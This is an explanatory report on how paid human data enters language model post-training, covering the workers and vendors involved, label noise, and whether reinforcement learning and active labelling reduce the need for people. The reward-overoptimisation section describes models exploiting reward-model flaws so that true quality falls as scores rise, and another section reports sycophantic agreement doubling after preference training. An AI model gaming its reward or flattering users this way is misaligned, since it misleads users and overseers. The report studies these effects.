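# Human-labelled data in language model training: its cost, the people who produce it, and whether reinforcement learning reduces the need for them

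## Where people enter the training of a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of the material for that further training comes from paid workers, who write example answers, pick the better of two answers, set problems, and write the criteria for scoring a model's work. This material is usually called human-labelled data, although much of the work is writing rather than labelling.

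A data worker is anyone who earns money by writing, ranking, labelling or checking data used to train or test an AI model. Annotators are data workers who label or rank material, usually without needing a professional qualification. Expert contractors, such as lawyers, physicians and physicists, sell professional or academic knowledge. Both groups mostly work through a data vendor, a company that recruits data workers and sells their output to AI developers.

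Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Often a program can compute the score without a person, which has led to the claim that human labelling is being phased out. Judging that claim requires knowing what people supplied before this shift, and at which stages of training.

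### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists the size of this text as more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5. People wrote much of that text, but not as data workers.

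Nearly all paid human input enters during post-training, which is all the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. That first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then goes on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

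Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still predicts the next token, but each example pairs a request with a good response. A paid person writes the response, known as a demonstration, and often the request too. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, needed about 10,000 examples at this stage, most of them written by people, according to Lambert. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic, meaning generated by a model.

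According to Lambert, preference training works partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person says which is better, a judgement called a preference comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the language model to raise its score. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, describes one recipe that uses it. In both methods, the paid person only judges answers and doesn't write any text. If a model makes the judgement instead, the result is called AI feedback.

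In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing its answer with a known one, running tests on its code, or checking its proof. People don't rank the outputs, but they still have to supply the problems, and usually the answers or tests as well. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, summarises the training sequence as supervised fine-tuning teaching form, preference tuning teaching taste, and verifiable rewards teaching judgement.

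Much work has no such check. For this work, developers buy rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Another model typically does the scoring. Developers also buy RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a model attempts tasks and receives an automatic score. People are paid to write the criteria, or to create the tasks and the files that make the simulated workplace believable.

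Real training is messier than this sequence suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, stresses that production teams keep updating their preference data, prompts and reward models, so RLHF is seldom a single pass. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began training its R1 model on supervised examples that an earlier version of the model had generated. It then ran reinforcement learning at large scale, returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Lambert reports that in some 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then distil them into one. A developer working this way may well need new problems and criteria in every specialism, even if it needs few in each.

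### One request, start to finish

A base model asked to summarise a lease, for example, might add another clause to it, because that is how such text tends to continue.

For supervised fine-tuning, a data worker might read a sample lease and write the summary a tenant would want, including the rent, the term, the notice period and who pays for roof repairs. After training on many such examples, about leases and other subjects, the model can write summaries too. Some of these are good, but others leave out important details, such as the penalty for moving out early.

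Next the model writes two summaries of a new lease. The first reads smoothly but omits the penalty, and the second is drier but includes it. An annotator who knows leases picks the second, but one who doesn't, or who is in a hurry, may pick the first, and the reward model then learns to favour smoothness. Ranking is quick, but its value depends on whether the annotator can spot the mistake.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a program can check whether the summary has the monthly rent right, but not whether it would warn a tenant about the things that matter. A property lawyer therefore writes a rubric that gives ten points for stating the early-exit penalty and five for the notice period, and deducts eight for inventing an obligation. A second lawyer checks the rubric against a few sample summaries. A model then uses it to score thousands of attempts that no lawyer will read. After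 training, other people test the finished model on leases it hasn't seen.

A single project can combine these jobs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer. On her first project for the vendor Mercor, several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make of a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On her next project, which was closer to classic annotation, she graded chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

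| Stage | Human input | Typical worker | What could replace the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing books, web pages, code | Authors writing for other purposes | Synthetic text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | Annotator; expert contractor for specialist subjects | Answers from another model |
| Preference training | Preference comparisons | Annotator | AI feedback |
| Verifiable rewards | Problems, known answers, tests | Programmer, mathematician, scientist | Existing problem sets; problems that a model generates |
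| Rubrics and RL environments | Criteria, tasks, simulated files | Expert contractor | Criteria and tasks that a model drafts |
| Final testing | Review of outputs, attempts to provoke failures | Annotator or expert contractor | Automatic tests; a model as grader |

The last column lists candidates, but it does not show how well each one works or how far the leading developers have adopted it. Anthropic includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training text of Claude Opus 5, so preference data had not disappeared by July 2026, but the entry does not specify whether people or models made the choices. Lambert acknowledges that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. He says much of the remaining human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

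### From developer to worker

The developer is at the top of the supply chain. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data for a wide range of tasks, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on data representing real office work. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical document that accompanies a release) that it hires workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Neither company says how many workers or hours this involves. Both also train on some conversations with users, where privacy settings and permissions allow. Users are unpaid, so they fall outside the definition of a data worker.

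According to Lambert, a developer buying preference data finds a vendor, signs a contract and agrees a long set of written instructions that covers many corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches partly for calibration and can expect to discard more of their data than of the later batches. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book workers weeks ahead.

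Three vendors come up most often. Scale AI, founded in 2016 and 49% owned by Meta, runs Remotasks, mainly for images and self-driving cars, and Outlier, for language models. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, recruits through its subsidiary DataAnnotation and sells products ranging from demonstrations to RL environments. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment firm that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, then began supplying professionals to produce training data because AI developers kept asking for them. 凤凰网 reports that, by Mercor's own count, about 30,000 of these professionals now work on its platform each week.

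Mercor relies heavily on revenue from a narrow group of customers, the model developers, according to company financial documents cited by Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

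Vendors and developers usually reach workers through either a platform or an outsourcing firm. Platforms use software to assign tasks and manage workers, while outsourcing firms use human managers, a distinction that *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) treats as central. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and Clickworker among the platforms for very small tasks, where people work as independent "work providers". Some outsourcing firms offer employment contracts. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study across Europe, Africa and Latin America, concludes that this arrangement is best understood as the same outsourcing and offshoring found in other global industries, with pay and job security varying by type of work and by place.

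The better-paid end draws on different people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Katya came in through an advertisement from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. It led to Mercor, and Mercor's managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". (An advertised rate like that one is not effective hourly pay, which divides earnings by all the time a person spends, including unpaid training, waiting and rejected work.)

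This makes the paid hours behind a model hard to count, and anyone who wants the total has to combine incomplete sources. A worker may not know which model the work is for, and the two developers' disclosures do not name their vendors.

### Three meanings of "reduce"

The claim that reinforcement learning reduces the need for human data could mean that a developer needs fewer human labels to reach a given result, that people work fewer paid hours in total, or that developers spend less money. One of these can easily be true while the others are false, as an example with invented numbers shows.

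Suppose that in year one a developer teaches its model to summarise leases using 20,000 preference comparisons, each of which takes six minutes of an annotator's time at $20 an hour. In year two the developer gets equally good summaries from 250 rubrics, each of which takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $60 an hour. Because this is cheaper, the developer then does the same for nine other kinds of legal document.

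| | Human-made items | Paid hours | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, leases | 20,000 comparisons | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Year two, leases | 250 rubrics | 500 | $30,000 |
| Year two, all ten document types | 2,500 rubrics | 5,000 | $300,000 |

Labels per result have fallen by almost 99%, but paid hours have risen to two and a half times their earlier level and spending to seven and a half times. If the developer had stopped at leases, all three would have fallen. Hours rise in this example because the developer decided to teach the model more things, and spending rises faster than hours because a lawyer's hour costs three times as much as an annotator's.

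The count of labels is also the least well defined of the three measures. A comparison takes minutes while a rubric can take an afternoon, and a rubric with twenty criteria could count as one label or as twenty. A paper that reports matching an older model with a tenth of the comparisons is therefore good evidence that fewer comparisons are needed, but it doesn't show what the developer did with the saving. Vendors' sales figures can mislead in the opposite direction because they measure spending. If work has moved from annotators to lawyers, who charge more, sales can rise while the number of hours falls.

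## Written demonstrations and ranked answers

How much human work demonstrations and preference comparisons require depends partly on what training can extract from a single example.

### Imitating a written answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a request x and a demonstration y. Training raises π(y | x), the probability that the model would produce y in reply to x. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

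SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

Because the model writes one token at a time, this loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If the model gives the next token of the demonstration a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. Tokens in the request usually don't count towards the loss. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, describes setting the loss on those tokens to zero so that the model learns only from the answers.

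This formula counts the demonstration as the only right answer. If the model assigns high probability to a different but equally good summary of a lease, the loss penalises it just as it would for nonsense. The demonstrations also include no examples of what to avoid.

### Learning from a choice between two answers

Preference comparisons supply that missing contrast. To turn them into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

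P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores until the choices that people actually made become probable:

Reward model loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its supervised starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could exploit flaws in the reward model.

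Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons. In place of a reward model's scores, it uses the language model's own probabilities, measured against π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))])

Here A is the preferred answer, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At first π and π₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. DPO saves computing and engineering work, but it learns only from stored pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers.

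The rejected answer also matters in training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI reports that further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made its model worse on every evaluation task, while DPO on the full pairs improved it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the rejected one.

### InstructGPT

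*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to write InstructGPT's demonstrations and rank its answers. To select them, OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate requests, and list the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and almost nine in ten had a degree.

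The training set for supervised fine-tuning held 12,725 examples. Most were short, and demonstrations for prompts that contractors wrote averaged 38 tokens. OpenAI made several examples from a single instruction by recombining the sample questions and answers inside it, so contractors completed fewer writing tasks than there were examples. The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts, about 80% of them from customers. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 customer prompts, without human labels.

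For each reward model prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives a comparison for every pair, or K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Across all 33,207 prompts, this makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

The number of those comparisons overstates how many separate judgements people made, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. This overlap also made the reward model overfit (learn the particular examples at the expense of new ones) in a single pass through the data when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons together as if they were unrelated. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together.

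In the main test, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A large quantity of training examples alone was not enough to match InstructGPT. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

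The people who produced InstructGPT's training data also judged its answers, which could have biased the results. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came from the same vendors, so the check is a better test of bias from individual taste than of bias from the kind of person who takes such work.

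### Dataset sizes since 2022

Meta used far more human data for Llama 2. Its vendors' annotators wrote the prompts and supplied 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 comparisons per demonstration. Meta's team moved its annotation effort to comparisons partly because it had reviewed 180 handwritten answers alongside the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often just as good.

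A reward model becomes less accurate when the language model's answers stop resembling those the reward model was trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons of its latest models' answers every week. The reward models were still improving with more data when the project ended.

Later open recipes use larger supervised datasets but rely much less on paid people. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Tülu 3 added its synthetic examples to existing instruction datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe with 150,000 preference pairs, reports that Olmo 3 used about 2.1 million supervised examples. About 302,000 of these examples draw on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

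*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a larger preference set for Olmo 3, with 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the stronger model's answer is marked as preferred, on the assumption that it is better. GPT-4.1 judges another 125,000. Neither method needs an annotator, but the labels can still be biased. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after this stage.

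The chipmaker Nvidia used human preference data to train its Nemotron models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 samples in which people made every choice. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. Science questions required a relevant degree, and coding questions required experience as a software engineer. Three to five people judged each sample, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. The prompts came from chatbot users and the answers from 17 models, so the annotators did not have to write either.

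| Data | Supervised examples | Comparisons | What people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 12,725 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | Demonstrations, rankings and prompts (customers wrote most of the ranked ones) |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Demonstrations, choices and prompts |
| Olmo 3 | About 2.1 million | 150,000 to 260,000 | Many of the prompts, mostly as unpaid users |
| HelpSteer3 | None | 40,476 | Every choice; users wrote the prompts |

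More human labels don't always make a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on just their 8,063 multilingual samples and another on all 40,476 samples. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick out the correct answer, the first scored 82.4% and the second 78.5%. Models learned different preferences about length and formatting from the English and multilingual labels, and mixing the labels lowered accuracy.

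### How many demonstrations are enough?

Supervised datasets grew about 165-fold between InstructGPT and Olmo 3. This seems to conflict with a well-known 2023 claim by Zhou and colleagues, based on a model called LIMA, that about 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations are enough. Meta's experience with Llama 2 partly supported the claim. Meta got better results when it replaced millions of examples from outside sources with a much smaller, cleaner set from its own vendors, but it said it needed tens of thousands of them.

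In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how a developer should divide a fixed budget of examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions, and school mathematics.

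Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, it was better to make a larger share of them comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. A better mix could therefore save 15,000 labels. This count assumes that demonstrations and comparisons cost the same, although a demonstration usually takes longer to produce.

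Leaving out demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The base model tended to reply with a word or a phrase instead of working through the problem, and it didn't learn the required layout from comparisons alone. When Raghavendra and colleagues spent even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first, performance on the mathematics test rose by 15 to 20%.

This suggests a way to reconcile LIMA with the huge datasets that followed. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model what an answer should look like, particularly if it already has the knowledge, but teaching it many separate skills takes more. Olmo 3's supervised data includes 186,345 examples of Python algorithms and 227,579 of using software tools, and people didn't have to write each one.

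### Why labels are noisy

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the second group 77.3%. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

An agreement rate of 73% implies that roughly one label in six goes against the more popular answer, if every pair of answers is equally hard and each contractor independently picks the more popular one with probability p. Two contractors agree if both pick it or both miss it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this to 0.73 gives a p of about 0.84. To save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, which left no way of spotting these labels. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three contractors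 would match the more popular answer 93% of the time but take three times the work.

Some pairs of answers are much harder to rank than others. Meta asked its annotators how much better the preferred answer was. On helpfulness, its reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they rated that answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. The annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs, where many labels are closer to random choices than to errors.

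High agreement can also come from cleaning the data. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But Nvidia's team had kept only the three closest judgements for each sample and discarded samples where even those were far apart. This filtering removes careless work, but also some questions on which reasonable people differ. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent disagreement as signal, because it gives each answer one score for everybody.

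Instructions also change the labels. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. The same person could therefore follow the instructions correctly and still rank the same two answers in opposite orders. For HelpSteer3, annotators judging code had to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on a set of coding questions where only correctness counted. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions were the reason for this score.

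The effect of fatigue is harder to isolate. An average HelpSteer3 sample has about 2,600 characters of conversation followed by two answers of about 1,700 each. Annotators therefore have roughly 1,000 words to read before making one choice, and a tired annotator will be tempted to skim. Lambert describes a known bias towards answers with a good opening. Skimming would produce this bias, but other causes could too.

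Adding annotators can cancel out random mistakes, but not a preference that most of them share. The best-measured example is a preference for longer answers. HelpSteer3's English reward model chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both the correct and incorrect answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias depends on the data and isn't an inevitable result of using human judgments.

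A confident tone can mislead annotators, just as the smooth lease summary that left out the exit penalty could. Correcting for this can go too far. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

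### What developers do not disclose

Most of these figures come from a few unusually open projects. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba). It checked them for ten things, including how each company chose its annotators, how much preference data it collected, and how it filtered that data. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama documents covered these in detail, and later ones from the same companies included far less.

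OpenAI reported the size of its preference data for InstructGPT but not for GPT-4 or its successors. Google gave no figure for any Gemini or Gemma model. Meta published a count for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3, though it said most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated. According to Chalkidis, the 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data. Recent documents also leave out the annotators' backgrounds and training.

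Commercial secrecy is one explanation. Chalkidis also suggests that developers may have had little new to report about human feedback, shifted their attention to reasoning and agents, or replaced much of the human data with synthetic data. These explanations imply very different amounts of remaining human work, and the documents don't show which is right. The move to synthetic data is therefore much better documented for open recipes than for the leading commercial models.

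Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Companies rarely publish their labelling instructions, so outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour reflects what annotators were asked to reward. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

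## How far a reward model can reuse human judgements

RLHF saves labour mainly through its reward model. People label a fixed set of comparisons once, and the reward model then scores answers that no person reads, as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

### Scored answers per label

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 human comparisons that take six minutes each, or 2,000 hours of work, and trains a reward model on them. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes 16 answers to each of 30,000 prompts. The reward model scores all 480,000 answers, or 24 for each human comparison. Annotators judging the same answers in pairs would have needed 24,000 hours. A second pass through the prompts would raise the ratio to 48 with no more human work.

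A Google DeepMind method described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure. At each step, it collects 64 comparisons, and the reward model scores 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. That makes 2,048 scored answers, or 32 per comparison.

The same labels can also help train several models. Meta's team used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from its largest *Llama 2* model, then trained the smaller models on those answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a post-training recipe that uses another developer's open reward model and takes its prompts from a public dataset, so this stage needs no new human labels.

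The ratio of scored answers to human labels has no upper limit, since sampling more answers only takes more computing. But the ratio includes wrong scores, and long training against the same reward model tends to produce more of them.

### Why a rising score can hide falling quality

The classic measurement of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Having people judge the answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

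They tested two ways of raising the score. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The curves they fitted to the gold score R were:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the answers have moved from the starting model's usual output (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's flaws eat into the improvement. For best-of-n, d depends only on n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

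| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, even though the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Results from reinforcement learning also peak and then decline, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance at which they peak.

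Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reward model is noisy, so picking high-scoring answers partly means picking lucky ones. This slows the gain but shouldn't reverse it. The second, to which they mainly attribute the fall, is that the reward model is scoring answers unlike any in the labelled set. For example, if longer answers were usually better among the labelled ones, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

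The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, didn't solve this in their tests. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

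More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model supplying the labels. The best gain they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion comparisons. A fit to log M was nearly as good in several of their tests, so the slowdown is better established than its exact form. All their comparisons were between answers from one unchanging model, so the result doesn't cover collecting new labels as the model changes.

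### Repeated collection rounds

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected new human comparisons of its latest models' answers every week. The 14 batches averaged about 101,000 comparisons each, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model as the batches came in. Labelling became harder as the model improved, because the two answers in a pair were more difficult to tell apart.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much such rounds help. If a developer splits a total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final quality is higher than with a single round by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from five to ten. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they didn't test. The extra rounds also don't reduce the part of the problem that comes from noise.

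A cheaper option is to update the reward model without collecting new human judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes a method in which the reward model learns from the language model's new answers, with the ambiguous ones filtered out. An experiment on image generators gives a reason for caution. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a frozen scorer's rank correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Retraining the scorer on its own labels raised the correlation briefly each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first retraining to 0.19 after the fourth.

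Scores don't always decay like this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge that scored whether answers were correct, using 25,600 samples from a small language model in training. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed flat, and its average score never exceeded the model's real accuracy. However, the questions had an answer key, so this is weaker evidence about matters of taste or helpfulness, for which preference comparisons are mostly used.

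### Getting more from each label

A developer who needs fresh labels can still try to buy fewer of them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and UCLA send people only the comparisons that a model has probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice, and reverses the labels where the two conflict most. People check the next most doubtful pairs. Their labels, together with the ones that look safest, form the training set for another round.

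The method used human labels for about 9,700 pairs, or 6%, of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. A language model trained on the resulting labels beat its supervised starting point 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on human labels for every pair. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them reached 87.7%.

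However, the "human" labels in these experiments came from an existing dataset, not from new annotation, and Xu and colleagues had first cleaned them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed the 25% that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. The corrected labels therefore drew on every human label in the set, and the cleaning made them easier for another reward model to learn. The 6% is better read as what a developer would need from annotators as consistent as the cleaned set, and real annotators are less consistent than that.

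Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People checked some of them, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had already judged. In each round, the team looked for new pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

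Human checking improved quality more than adding pairs did. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method in the first round, adding pairs filtered only by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and AI assistants. Checking facts and running code presumably takes longer than picking a favourite, so using fewer labels may not reduce working hours by the same proportion. The paper's main text doesn't say how many pairs people checked, so the number of labels saved can't be calculated.

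The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari and colleagues. Their method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and selects the comparisons whose outcome the reward model is least sure about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, a 9-billion-parameter model matched the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which also judged the results.

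Using this method with human annotators would also change how they work. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and training has to wait for the annotators in each one. Weekly deliveries would be too slow, so a developer might need annotators on call, and paying them to wait would reduce the saving.

Other 2026 methods are also selective about what to label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) trains several reward models and requests a label only where they disagree about the best answer. The reward models label the remaining pairs. Those labels are used to train the language model but never the reward models, which would otherwise be trained on their own mistakes. AERO outperformed three rival methods on two small models for the same number of requested labels, but here too a reward model supplied the requested labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) focuses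 on choosing the most informative pair of answers to each prompt, and lists an interface for collecting human annotations as future work.

The multiplier looks more modest when the labels actually came from people. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 HH-RLHF labels and used it to label many more pairs. The resulting labels were as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original ones, a gain of two to five times. Performance started to rise after about 100 labels. Gao and colleagues had found almost no improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons, so the minimum number of labels needed may have dropped, although the two methods are quite different.

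### How accurate reward models are

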